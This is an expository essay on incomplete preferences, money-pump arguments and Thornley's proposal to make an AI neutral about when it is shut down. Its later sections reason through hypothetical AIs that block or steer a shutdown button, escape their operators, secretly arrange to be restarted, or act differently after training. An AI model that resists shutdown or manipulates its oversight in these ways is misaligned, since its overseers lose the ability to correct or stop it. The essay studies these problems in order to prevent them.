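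Defenders of the argument reply that this contract needn't be the best one for the argument to work. They claim only that strongly incomplete preferences always leave room for some improvement, so an agent whose preferences leave no room can't have strongly incomplete ones. This is a fair reply to Richardson, but it depends on an improvement always existing, and none exists when C had no probability to begin with or when nobody will ever offer one of the swaps.

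### If the preferences are not strongly incomplete

The second half of the argument is that if preferences over finitely many options aren't strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them. Wentworth and Lorell prove this by repeatedly merging sets of options that have no preferences between them, but there is a shorter way to see it.

Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z. Then it has no preference between X and Z either, because otherwise X, Z and Y would be a strongly incomplete trio. We can therefore sort the options into groups so that the agent has preferences only between options from different groups.

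Given any two groups, the agent prefers every option in one to every option in the other. Suppose it prefers X to Z, which is in a different group, and let X′ be another option in X's group. The agent must have a preference between X′ and Z, since they are in different groups. If it preferred Z to X′, then by transitivity it would prefer X to X′, but it has no preferences between options in the same group. So it prefers X′ to Z, and the same reasoning applies to the other options in Z's group. We can therefore number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

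This result is weaker than it sounds, because it treats every remaining gap as a tie. The pizza customer from 2019 has only one gap, between pepperoni and mushroom, so her preferences are not strongly incomplete. We can represent them with a utility function that assigns 0 to cheese, 1 to pepperoni, 1 to mushroom and 2 to both toppings. By this standard, Wentworth's original example of an agent without a utility function does have one. The customer still refuses to trade either single topping for the other, but *Why Not Subagents?* allows for that by supposing that a utility maximizer may need a small incentive to trade.

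If we add "mushroom plus a dollar" to the menu and the customer still has no preference between that and pepperoni, her preferences become strongly incomplete. So whether an agent counts as a utility maximizer can depend on how finely we describe its options.

### Why the two men might not sign

Even if a contract would benefit both men, they may fail to agree on one. In the second pizza example, David would like to give way with a probability just above 1/6, which gives him almost all of the gain, while John would like that probability to be just below 2/3. If neither knows how much the other cares about anchovy, each has a reason to exaggerate. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller with private valuations can't in general be sure of making every trade that would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidizes them. Contracts also take time and money,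 and the parties may dislike haggling or leaving the choice of pizza to chance.

Wentworth and Lorell allow that a system could end up with dominated preferences, but only if bargaining breaks down. Bargaining often does break down, so subagents' incentive to complete their joint preferences is weaker evidence than it may seem that they will succeed.

*Why Not Subagents?* also assumes that the two men have the same beliefs about the offers they will get. Suppose they will get one offer, as before, but John thinks there is an 80% chance that they will start with mushroom, while David thinks there is an 80% chance that they will start with anchovy. Each expects to be the one who usually gives way. John will sign only if David's probability of giving up his veto is more than twice John's, and David will sign only if it is less than half of John's, so no contract of this kind satisfies both.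 Wentworth and Lorell suggest that different beliefs might make other contracts possible, such as a bet on which pizza the men will start with.

Another difficulty is that a pizza can be worth having for the trades it makes possible. If many vegetarians want to swap their sausage pizza for mushroom, John and David should hold on to a mushroom pizza even though neither likes it much. The mushroom pizza loses that value as fewer vegetarians are left. A contract that fixes one ranking of the pizzas would soon be out of date, so the men would need to agree on a policy for which trades to accept at each time and after each piece of news. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, and think most of their argument would still hold if it used these changing values instead of fixed utilities.

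### Complete markets and the representative agent

The essay's alternative title for economists is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". A market is complete when people can trade claims, such as a promise to pay $100 if it rains in June, on every possible future event. With enough of these claims, traders can share their risks in advance, as John and David do with their contract.

The earlier example of Ann and Ben shows how this can give a market a single utility function. Ann holds only shares and Ben holds only bonds. If the shares pay out, Ann has $200 and Ben has $100. If the bonds pay out, the amounts are reversed, and so is the market's mix of shares and bonds.

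Now suppose both consider the two results equally likely and dislike risk, so each prefers a certain $150 to an even chance of $100 or $200. They agree in advance that whoever gets the payout will give the other $50. Whichever result occurs, Ann then has $150 in shares and Ben has $150 in bonds. The market always holds 15 shares and 15 bonds, and the hidden difference in wealth is gone. But if Ann keeps her wealth in shares because she is sure that shares will pay out, she won't sign the contract.

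Economists call a single utility maximizer whose choices match those of a whole market a representative agent. (They also use the term for an average household in a simplified model of the economy.) Some economists deny that real markets have a representative agent, and *Why Not Subagents?* responds, "why aren't you rich yet?" If a market has no representative agent, its traders could all gain from a contract that completes their preferences, and whoever arranged the contract could charge a share of the gain. Wentworth and Lorell like their theorem because it means that either a useful model holds in the real world or there is money to be made.

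This argument isn't very strong when applied to actual markets. Most people can't insure themselves against choosing the wrong career, for example, because nobody else can check how hard they tried. An economist who knows that such a contract would be valuable still can't sell it if nobody can enforce it. Wentworth himself considers market efficiency a very good approximation for many purposes, but he gives the trading firm Renaissance as an exception, because it makes far more money than its staff and capital could earn elsewhere.

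Even a complete market has no single utility function. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weights that depend on what each member starts with. If Ann had started richer than Ben, their contract would have left her with more than half of the wealth, and the market would have held more shares than bonds.

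The pizza contracts also reflect a choice of weights for John and David. Equal weights give the ranking in the first contract. In the second, David has twice John's weight, which ties anchovy and pepperoni at 7/3, so a random number can decide between them. The hidden state that Wentworth described in 2019 therefore still matters, but only through the parties' bargaining positions when they sign.

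### Agents with nobody to bargain with

A program with one imprecise evaluator has no subagents who could sign a contract, but its preferences can still be strongly incomplete. For example, the program that compared Low, Middle and High prefers High to Low and has a gap between Middle and each of the others. Under the stay-put rule, it does not trade Low for Middle or Middle for High, so it can stay at Low even when it could reach High by trading through Middle.

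The program's designer could fix this by making it act on the higher estimate whenever a swap is free. This completes its preferences without a contract or a random number, because there are no competing interests to balance. The reason for the fix is also different, since the higher estimate is more likely to be right, whereas neither John nor David is wrong about anchovy.

The case is less clear for a single agent that cares about two things and has no view about how to weigh them. Suppose it has the preferences of John and David together, and someone offers to bind it to the contract before the first pizza example begins. The contract changes the result in two of the six combinations of starting pizza and offer. It replaces mushroom with anchovy in one and anchovy with pepperoni in the other, and the agent has a gap between the two pizzas each time. So the contract never gives the agent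 a pizza that it prefers to the one it would have had.

Atticus faced this same problem when a coin flip determined which fruit he had. Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to sign, because the contract raises the chance of pepperoni and lowers the chance of mushroom. Statewise Maximality lets it refuse. John and David don't face this problem, because each wants to maximize his own expected utility and can see that the contract raises it. Defenders of the argument need something like Francis and Gustafsson's case for Stochastic Dominance to extend it to an agent without subagents. That case is strong, but it doesn't appear in the essay on contracts.

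### The objection from planning

Elliott Thornley accepts that the contract can improve on the vetoes, but objects that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. It assumes that the agent turns down an offer whenever one of its utility functions ranks the new option below the current one, without considering later offers. This is the stay-put rule applied to several utility functions, and Thornley calls it a myopic veto rule. An agent that compares whole series of trades would already trade mushroom for anchovy if it knew that it could then trade anchovy for pepperoni, so it would gain nothing from a contract.

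Thornley presents this as a dilemma. If the agent can see the later offers, it can plan for them and keep the gaps in its preferences. If it can't see them, it may end up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, but it won't know it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that its subagents are oddly inconsistent, because they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this may be realistic if someone or something else sets the agent's preferences. For example, a designer, evolution or neural network training could shape a short-sighted agent so that it does well over many trades. This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it changes the conclusion. The usual claim is that a capable agent will notice its own losses and complete its preferences, whereas in this version the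 process that made the agent completes them.

Closing a gap also doesn't always benefit the designer. Suppose a short-sighted agent can take either an apple or an orange. In one deal, a trader would later offer an apple and a dollar for the orange, so an agent that took the apple misses a dollar. In the other, the trader would offer an orange and a dollar for the apple, so taking the orange is the mistake. If the two deals are equally likely, the agent makes a mistake half the time, whether it always takes the apple, always takes the orange or tosses a coin. If the first deal has a probability of 60%, a designer who makes the agent always take the orange reduces the chance of a mistake to 40%. To reduce it to zero, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead doesn't need complete preferences.

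Wentworth replies that looking ahead isn't enough, because the planner also has to know which offers will come. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, they don't yet know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. Wentworth suspects that small decision trees make planning look easier than it is in a world with many possible trades.

But a planner can manage with probabilities. Suppose the agent has mushroom, someone offers anchovy for it, and there is a chance r that someone will later offer pepperoni for the anchovy. The plan to accept both offers gives pepperoni with probability r and anchovy otherwise. Its expected utility is 3 − r under David's utility function, which is always more than mushroom's 1. Under John's, it is 1 + 2r, which is at least mushroom's 2 when r is at least 1/2. In that case, neither function ranks the plan below keeping mushroom, and the planner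 follows it. If r is lower, the planner has a gap between the two options and may choose either.

The same method works for larger trees, although the calculations may become too long for a real agent. A planner with the wrong probabilities may choose badly, but so may an agent with complete preferences. Wentworth is right that ignorance of future offers makes planning harder, but this doesn't give the planner a reason to complete its preferences.

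Sami Petersen, who worked out a planning rule for agents with gaps, challenges the essay's defenders to name a commitment that the agent itself, and not just its negotiating subagents, would strictly prefer to what it would otherwise have done. The first pizza contract seems to meet this challenge for an agent that follows the stay-put rule and accepts Stochastic Dominance. But no such commitment can exist for a planner whose rule already excludes every plan that is worse than another available plan. Any commitment it strictly preferred would be a better plan, and it would already have chosen that plan or one at least as good.

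The argument therefore fails to show that avoiding dominated strategies requires complete preferences, though it is closer to the truth about behaviour. As we saw with the fruit salad, a planner that can toss coins may look like an expected-utility maximizer in any single series of choices. If it settles at the start on one plan for its whole life, an observer may never discover the gaps in its preferences, and it would look much like an agent that had signed a contract on its first day.

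A planner may also have no reason to protect its gaps. An agent that prefers one option to another has a reason to refuse any change that would reverse that preference, because it would then choose the option it now likes less. If it has a gap between the two, gaining a preference for either might never lead it to choose something it now likes less. Thornley regards this as a serious limitation for anyone who wants an agent to keep its gaps. He mentions the philosopher Timothy L. Williamson's argument that such agents will often prefer to keep them, since a new preference can affect choices between other options, but he didn't find the short version convincing.

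In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (October 2023), Wentworth returned to the argument and was still unsure whether Petersen's rule escapes it. He distinguishes the preferences a designer feeds into a decision rule from those the agent reveals in its behaviour, and thinks the important question is whether the revealed preferences remain incomplete. Petersen replies that choices alone often can't settle this.

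## An AI with no preference about when it is shut down

Wentworth and Petersen disagree about revealed preferences partly because of a proposed use for preferential gaps. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. The shutdown problem is to design a useful AI that doesn't interfere with its own shutdown. Thornley proposes to solve it by training the AI to have incomplete preferences.

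His proposal is about runs, which are possible histories of the AI from start to shutdown. The AI should have ordinary preferences between runs of the same length, but a gap between any two runs of different lengths. For example, if its job is to earn money for its owner, it prefers a ten-day run that earns $200 to a ten-day run that earns $100. But it has no preference between either of these and a five-day run, however much that run earns. No bonus is large enough to close these gaps, unlike the one between the apple and the orange.

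### Why complete preferences cause trouble

Suppose an AI with complete preferences has no preference between the five-day run and the ten-day run that earns $100. It must then be indifferent between them, so it prefers the ten-day run that earns $200 to the five-day run. If it is instead indifferent between the five-day run and the $200 run, it prefers the five-day run to the $100 run. So it can be neutral about length in at most one of the two comparisons. An AI that cares about many different amounts of money will nearly always prefer one length to the other, which gives it a reason either to prevent its shutdown or to bring it about, perhaps by misbehaving until someone switches it off.

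Designers could also train the AI to dislike interfering with its shutdown. Thornley thinks they should try, but he worries that the AI will learn to dislike the wrong things, because what counts as interference depends on complicated human preferences. For example, manipulating the user to avoid shutdown counts, but avoiding it by doing good work doesn't. The length of a run is much easier to define. Neutrality about length should also work when the AI's other goals are bad, so it could protect us even from an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

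Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. This suggests that his AI might choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that an AI in the real world rarely chooses between options with known shutdown times. It might shut down early or late whatever it does, so its options are usually lotteries over the same shutdown times, and it can have preferences between those lotteries.

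In one of his examples, an AI can leave the shutdown button alone or pay a dollar to block it:

| Action | Chance of a short run | Earnings in a short run | Chance of a long run | Earnings in a long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 90% | $1 | 10% | $3 |
| Block | 10% | $0 | 90% | $2 |

On average, blocking the button earns $1.80 and leaving it alone earns $1.20, so an AI that maximizes expected earnings blocks it. But leaving it alone earns a dollar more than blocking, whether the run is short or long. Blocking has the higher average only because it makes a long run more likely.

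Thornley therefore adds a principle called Timestep Dominance. Under it, the AI prefers one lottery to another if its expected result is at least as good given each possible shutdown time, and better given at least one. The AI then strictly prefers to leave the button alone. In a 2025 version of the proposal, the AI maximizes expected utility but ignores how its actions change the probabilities of different shutdown times. It behaves much as you would if you were certain you could not affect when you die.

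### Subagents who want different shutdown times

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth describes a simplified version of Thornley's AI as two subagents. He divides runs into those in which someone presses the shutdown button and those in which nobody does:

| Subagent | Two pressed runs | Two unpressed runs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours pressing | Ranks them as the AI does | Indifferent | Prefers the pressed run |
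| Favours not pressing | Indifferent | Ranks them as the AI does | Prefers the unpressed run |

Requiring a unanimous vote of the subagents gives the AI the right preferences. If both runs are of the same kind, one subagent prefers one of them and the other doesn't object. If the runs are of different kinds, the subagents disagree, which leaves a gap in the AI's preferences.

For an AI that could shut down at many different times, Wentworth suggests one subagent for each time, each favouring its own, but two subagents are enough. Both rank runs of equal length as the AI does, but one ranks every longer run above every shorter one, and the other does the reverse. We can therefore describe an AI with a hundred possible shutdown times as either a hundred subagents or two.

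Petersen suggests an even larger committee, with a member for every complete ranking that fits the preferences. The committee has five members even with just one pressed run and two unpressed ones, because the pressed run can rank above, between or below the other two, or tie with either. Wentworth replies that he does not need the full set.

A single trained network could have the right preferences without containing these committees. Petersen points out that building a group agent from subagents is different from building one agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley's training method rewards a single network for its choices and doesn't give it separate evaluators with vetoes. Training might still produce something like these evaluators. We could check by removing parts of the network, as with the program that ranks pizzas.

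Wentworth's committee also gives the wrong answer about the button if its members maximize expected utility. Suppose each member values a run of its favourite length at $10 plus what the run earns, and any other run at nothing. The member who favours short runs values Leave at $9.90 and Block at $1. The other member values Leave at $1.30 and Block at $10.80. They disagree, so the committee has a gap between Leave and Block, whereas Thornley's AI strictly prefers Leave. The committee matches the AI's preferences between runs that are certain to happen, but not its preferences between lotteries.

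### Suzumura consistency and Strong Maximality

Thornley also needs his AI to be capable, and an AI that keeps losing money through its gaps wouldn't be. Petersen wrote *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* to show that an agent can keep its gaps without this cost. He assumes the no-cycle condition that Bradley defends, which is called Suzumura consistency after the economist Kotaro Suzumura:

$$\text{If } X_1 \succeq X_2 \succeq \dots \succeq X_n, \text{ then not } X_n \succ X_1.$$

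Bossert and Suzumura showed that an agent's preferences satisfy this condition exactly when you can extend them to a complete and transitive ranking without losing any strict preference or turning any indifference into a preference. If the agent's preferences are complete, the condition implies that they are transitive.

Bradley also proposes a choice rule called Strong Maximality for such agents. The agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another available option. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers no better than an eliminated one, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more.

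Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a preferential gap between X and Z. These preferences aren't transitive, but they are Suzumura consistent. The ordinary Maximization Rule eliminates only Y, so it permits Z. Strong Maximality also eliminates Z, because Z is no better than Y. If the preferences were transitive, the agent would prefer X to Z, and both rules would eliminate Z.

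Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves something to choose if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent. It leaves nothing for the coffee drinker who prefers three lumps of sugar to one but is indifferent between one and two, and between two and three. The rule eliminates one lump because he prefers three. It then eliminates two lumps because they are no better than one, and three because they are no better than two.

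### Dynamic Strong Maximality on a small tree

Strong Maximality still permits the loss in the two-offer pump if the agent looks only at the current node. At the second offer, the agent has a gap between the orange and the apple minus a dollar, so it may take either. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore adds a condition about the past. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may follow a plan if:

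- the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, and
- no other such plan was more choiceworthy earlier.

Petersen summarizes the second condition as a ban on plans that were strictly dominated earlier by another currently acceptable plan. We should take "strictly dominated" to mean that the other plan was acceptable earlier and this one wasn't. If it meant only that the agent preferred the other plan, the agent could still take A−, because it never preferred the orange to A−.

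Here is how the rule works in the two-offer pump:

| Point of choice | Plans still available | Acceptable by Strong Maximality | Permitted after checking the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | A, B, A− | A, B | A, B |
| Second offer | B, A− | B, A− | B |

At the first offer, A rules out A−, but the agent may aim for either the apple (A) or the orange (B). If it takes B, it can no longer get A. Both B and A− are now acceptable by Strong Maximality, but of these two only B was acceptable at the start, so the agent keeps B.

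The history rule gives the same result here, but when something goes wrong it can forbid every option, as we saw with the rotten orange. Dynamic Strong Maximality avoids this because it compares only the plans that are acceptable now. If none of them was acceptable at the start, it doesn't rule any of them out for that reason, and the agent can take the best of what is left.

Dynamic Strong Maximality also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, even if they aren't transitive. Under the history rule, the laptop program that had given up A for C had to refuse B, although it prefers B to C. Dynamic Strong Maximality lets it take B, because doing so is the only acceptable plan left. A program that had been told about all three laptops at the start would have kept A.

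### What Petersen proves

How well an agent does also depends on how it looks ahead. A naive agent picks the best plan available at each node, assumes it will follow that plan, and reconsiders at the next node. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction to rule out plans it wouldn't carry out. If it could break a later tie in several ways, it solves the tree separately for each way and compares the solutions, a method Petersen takes from Rabinowicz.

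*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves the following results for agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences:

| Kind of agent | When it knows the whole tree | When chance events occur |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, with Strong Maximality | No forcing money pump works on it | No result |
| Naive, with the dynamic rule | It reaches only outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start | It stays consistent if the chances don't depend on its later plans |
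| Sophisticated, with Strong Maximality | It may miss something better | No guarantee |
| Sophisticated, with the dynamic rule | It reaches a strongly maximal outcome | It stays consistent even if the chances depend on its later plans |

Here, "consistent" means the agent permits a plan at the start exactly when it would still permit the rest of that plan later. This rules out missed sure gains as well as sure losses. For example, an agent that knows Gustafsson's four offers in advance ends up with a free apple or a free orange. Strong Maximality alone doesn't guarantee this for a sophisticated agent, because an agent using backward induction compares options within one branch and can miss a better option elsewhere in the tree.

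The naive agent needs the extra assumption about chances because it doesn't check how its later choices might affect earlier events. Suppose a very reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Your chance of seeing a full box then depends on what you plan to do after you see it. The result for the sophisticated agent also covers cases like this.

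Both results about chance events also require the agent to rank the remaining parts of its plans the same way as time passes. Petersen assumes that, on each of the agent's utility functions, the value of a plan before a chance event is the probability-weighted average of the values of its continuations. He calls this assumption Material Planning. He also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities, so the results don't cover an agent like Bewley's, which has many probabilities for the same event.

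We need no special theorem to show that a resolute agent can avoid losses, because it picks a good plan at the start and follows it. Petersen makes the more interesting claim that even an agent that reconsiders at every node can avoid them. If the agent can follow the rule and the assumptions hold, this is a strong answer to the argument that a capable agent must complete its preferences.

In a talk at Oxford, Petersen (2024) described similar results, including a proof that the ordinary Maximization Rule and backward induction aren't enough even if preferences are acyclic. Petersen lists a paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on the philosophy directory PhilPeople, the paper seeks the most permissive rule that agents with incomplete but transitive preferences can use. The 2023 results didn't require transitivity.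 Thornley's proposal isn't weakened by assuming transitivity, since preferences that compare only runs of equal length can easily be transitive.

### A mule between hay and water

Even if the AI doesn't lose money, its rule might gradually remove the gaps in its preferences that Thornley needs. Each option it gives up can rule out later options, so after many choices it might behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and defines trammelling as a reduction in the set of permitted options through repeated choice.

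He and Eric Chen argue that this doesn't happen if the agent knows what it might face. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there. But it was free to choose either at the start, and it hasn't formed a preference for hay by walking towards it. In the same way, an agent that keeps its orange rather than take A− is only completing a plan it chose freely.

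The argument doesn't cover options that the AI never considered. Suppose an AI chooses between a short run that earns $5 and a long run that earns $5, and picks the long one. It then discovers it can switch to a short run that earns $4. It has no preference between its long run and the new option, but the new option is worse than the short run it gave up. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* extends the dynamic rule to such discoveries, and under the extended rule the AI must keep its long run. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, because the rule now forces a choice between two options the AI can't compare.

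He proves that this has limits. If the AI discovers new ways to reach known options, but no new options, its free choices remain free. If new options appear, the AI still chooses freely between any that it can't compare, as long as it has never known of anything better than any of them.

To generalize this, he sorts options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. If the agent's preferences are transitive and such a sorting is possible, the choice between the best options in each class always stays free, so there are at least as many of these options as classes. For Thornley's AI, runs of the same length form a class, so its choice between the best short run and the best long run stays free however many discoveries it makes.

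This fits the proposal well, since the AI is supposed to choose the best run of each length. But the guarantee covers only a small share of the options. With three lengths and a hundred possible earnings for each, it protects at least three runs out of 300. It also doesn't cover every agent with gaps in its preferences. The $10 committee can't compare an apple with an orange, but it can compare both with an apple plus $20, so its options can't be sorted into such classes.

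These limits apply when there are no chance events. Petersen left the combination of chance events and unforeseen options for later work, although an AI in the real world would face both.

### Permitted choices and actual behaviour

Wentworth objects that Petersen's definition of trammelling misses the problem. He says that if an AI chooses a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, all the trammelling happens at once. The AI might pick a plan in which the shutdown button gets pressed and make sure that it does, or pick one in which it doesn't and stop its operators from pressing it. In the second case, it doesn't help the operators that the AI could equally well have chosen the first plan.

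Petersen replies that what the AI may choose at the start matters because it shows whether the AI minds shifting probability between runs of different lengths. If only long runs were acceptable, the AI would have a reason to make them more likely. He agrees that a free choice at the start isn't enough to make an AI safe to shut down. Thornley's other principles have to determine how it treats the button.

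He also denies that a single choice reveals a complete ranking. We can turn one of his examples into an offer of two gifts. The agent first chooses between an apple and an orange plus a dollar. It then chooses between an apple plus a dollar and an orange, and keeps both gifts. If it takes an apple first and an orange second, it misses both dollars, so Dynamic Strong Maximality forbids that pair. The other three are permitted:

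| First gift | Second gift | Complete ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple + $1 | Strongly prefers apples |
| Orange + $1 | Orange | Strongly prefers oranges |
| Orange + $1 | Apple + $1 | Cares more about the dollar than the fruit |

No single complete ranking permits all three, because it would have to treat the apple as exactly as good as the orange plus a dollar, and the apple plus a dollar as exactly as good as the orange. The orange alone would then be better than the orange plus a dollar. So if we could watch the agent face the same offers many times, its choices might reveal the gaps in its preferences. But each pair on its own fits a complete ranking, and an AI that could escape its operators may need only one run to do so. Wentworth is therefore right that Petersen's theorems don't settle the safety question, though they show that the gaps needn't disappear.

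Another critic describes an AI that lets itself be switched off because it has secretly arranged to be switched on again later, in better conditions. This amounts to trading A for B and then B for A+. An agent that refuses because it can't compare A with B misses a sure gain, while one that accepts behaves like subagents who have struck a bargain. Petersen answers that his rule lets the agent finish with either B or A+ and requires neither. That is correct, but the rule forbids finishing with A, so the agent always trades A for B. If that trade changes whether the shutdown button gets pressed, the AI reliably influences the button, even though it may still finish with either B or A+.

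### A plan to steer the shutdown button

Wentworth also worries that the two subagents might bargain before the AI acts. They could agree to have the button pressed when short runs are especially profitable and to prevent this when long runs are. Petersen replies that his results don't rely on subagents. But Thornley's principle creates a version of the problem even for an AI without subagents.

Suppose the AI will soon learn which of two equally likely markets it is in. In one, a short run earns $100 and a long run earns $10. In the other, the amounts are reversed. If the AI leaves the button alone, the two lengths are equally likely. It can also pay $1 to influence the button, which makes the more profitable length 90% likely.

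Once the AI knows its market, Timestep Dominance tells it to leave the button alone. Whichever length the run turns out to have, steering would cost it a dollar. Before it knows its market, the same principle favours a plan to steer:

| Plan | Average earnings given a short run | Average earnings given a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone in both markets | $55 | $55 |
| Steer in both markets | $90 | $90 |

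If the AI leaves the button alone, half of its short runs occur in the market where they earn $100 and half in the market where they earn $10, for an average of $55. If it steers, 90% of its short runs earn $99 and the rest earn $9, for an average of $90. Long runs have the same averages. Steering makes each run length more likely in the market where that length earns more, but the overall chance of a short run is 50% under both plans, so steering doesn't make the AI run longer on average.

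The AI therefore prefers the plan to steer, but foresees that it won't follow that plan. If someone offers a device that will steer the button automatically for an extra $30, the AI should buy it, because $60 is better than $55 for both lengths. The $30 is a sure loss, since the AI could have steered the button itself, and the loss comes from strict preferences rather than from a choice at a preferential gap.

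Dynamic Strong Maximality doesn't prevent the loss. Once the AI learns which market it is in, leaving the button alone is the only acceptable plan, so following the rule can't lead it to steer. Petersen's theorems don't apply because the example violates Material Planning. Leaving the button alone is better in each market, so under Material Planning it would also be better before the AI learns this. The example also violates independence, so no committee of expected-utility maximizers can represent these preferences.

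Thornley answers the money pump objection by saying that designers can train the AI to make a plan and stick to it. This would save the $30, but the plan the AI prefers at the start is to influence when the button is pressed, which the designers wanted to prevent. They would rather have an AI that forgets the plan and leaves the button alone. Even that AI has a reason to set up an automatic process in advance if it gets the chance.

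The example depends on the AI being able to act before it learns something that affects the value of a short or long run. That doesn't seem unusual for an AI that plans ahead. The designers could add a stronger aversion to steering, or make the drawbacks of steering outweigh its benefits, but then they wouldn't be relying on incomplete preferences alone. Petersen said in the discussion of his post that he hadn't yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both his rule and all of Thornley's principles.

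### Would complete preferences be simpler?

Some critics argue that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, you could build a similarly capable one with complete preferences. They say it would often be simpler, because it wouldn't need to remember what it gave up or follow a special rule for options it can't rank. One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* adds that if a complete ranking can explain all of an agent's choices afterwards, we might as well build the agent that has that ranking.

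This is a reasonable argument about capability. An AI that always prefers longer runs could earn as much money as Thornley's AI, and its designers could describe its goal in one line. But it would have a reason to resist shutdown, and the preference gaps are meant to remove that reason. The commenter's suggestion also works only after the agent has chosen. Before then, the complete ranking rules out some choices that an agent with gaps might make, as in the example with the two gifts.

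A better candidate is a utility maximizer that believes it can't affect when it shuts down. It has complete preferences and, as Thornley says, his AI would behave in much the same way. But the belief is false, and a capable AI might discover this. Thornley's AI can know that blocking the button would work, because it ignores that effect when it ranks its options. Whether this is more stable than a false belief depends on what training produces. If training tends to find simple solutions, the critics have a point, because an AI could learn a complete ranking that happens to give the right behaviour in training and then resist shutdown elsewhere.

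### Training agents to vary the length of their runs

Thornley's method for creating the gaps gives an agent less reward when it repeats a length it has already chosen. Suppose an agent does two runs and can choose a short or a long one each time. A perfect run earns 1, but the second run earns only 0.9 if it has the same length as the first. If the agent always chooses the same length, it earns 1.9. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it repeats itself half the time and earns an average of 1.95.

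An agent that remembered its first choice could earn 2 by switching every time. Thornley doesn't want the agent to choose so predictably, so it must not be able to see or remember the lengths of its earlier runs. Without that information, it does best by choosing at random.

In 2024, Thornley and co-authors tested this on simple reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The agents moved around small grids, collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The reward counted coins as a share of the most an agent could collect in a run of the same length. Adding coins to the longer run therefore gave the agent no reason to choose it more often, which is how an agent with a gap should respond to a sweetening.

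The experimenters measured two things. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality measures how unpredictable its choice of length is, using Shannon entropy:

$$-\sum_{\ell} P(\ell)\log_2 P(\ell),$$

where P(ℓ) is the probability that the agent chooses length ℓ. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1. One that chooses the long run 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always makes the same choice scores 0. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and in 2025 Thornley concluded that the method works well in this simple setting.

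That is encouraging evidence that designers can train the basic pattern of choice. It is weaker evidence about a capable AI, which might work out from other clues which lengths it chose before, or behave differently once it realizes that training is over. Choosing at random between two lengths in a grid is also different from leaving a shutdown button alone when blocking it would benefit the AI. Thornley relies on further principles to infer the second behavior from the first.

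The gridworld experiments don't test sequential trades. The agents make a series of moves, but nobody offers them a short run in exchange for a long one, and then a poorer version of the long run in exchange for the short one. To test for exploitation, the experimenters would have to make such offers within a single run and check whether the agent ends up with something worse than it could have kept. An agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality would also need to remember which plans were open to it at the start of that run. The training method allows this, since it hides only the lengths of earlier runs, but it doesn't teach the agent to use such a memory.
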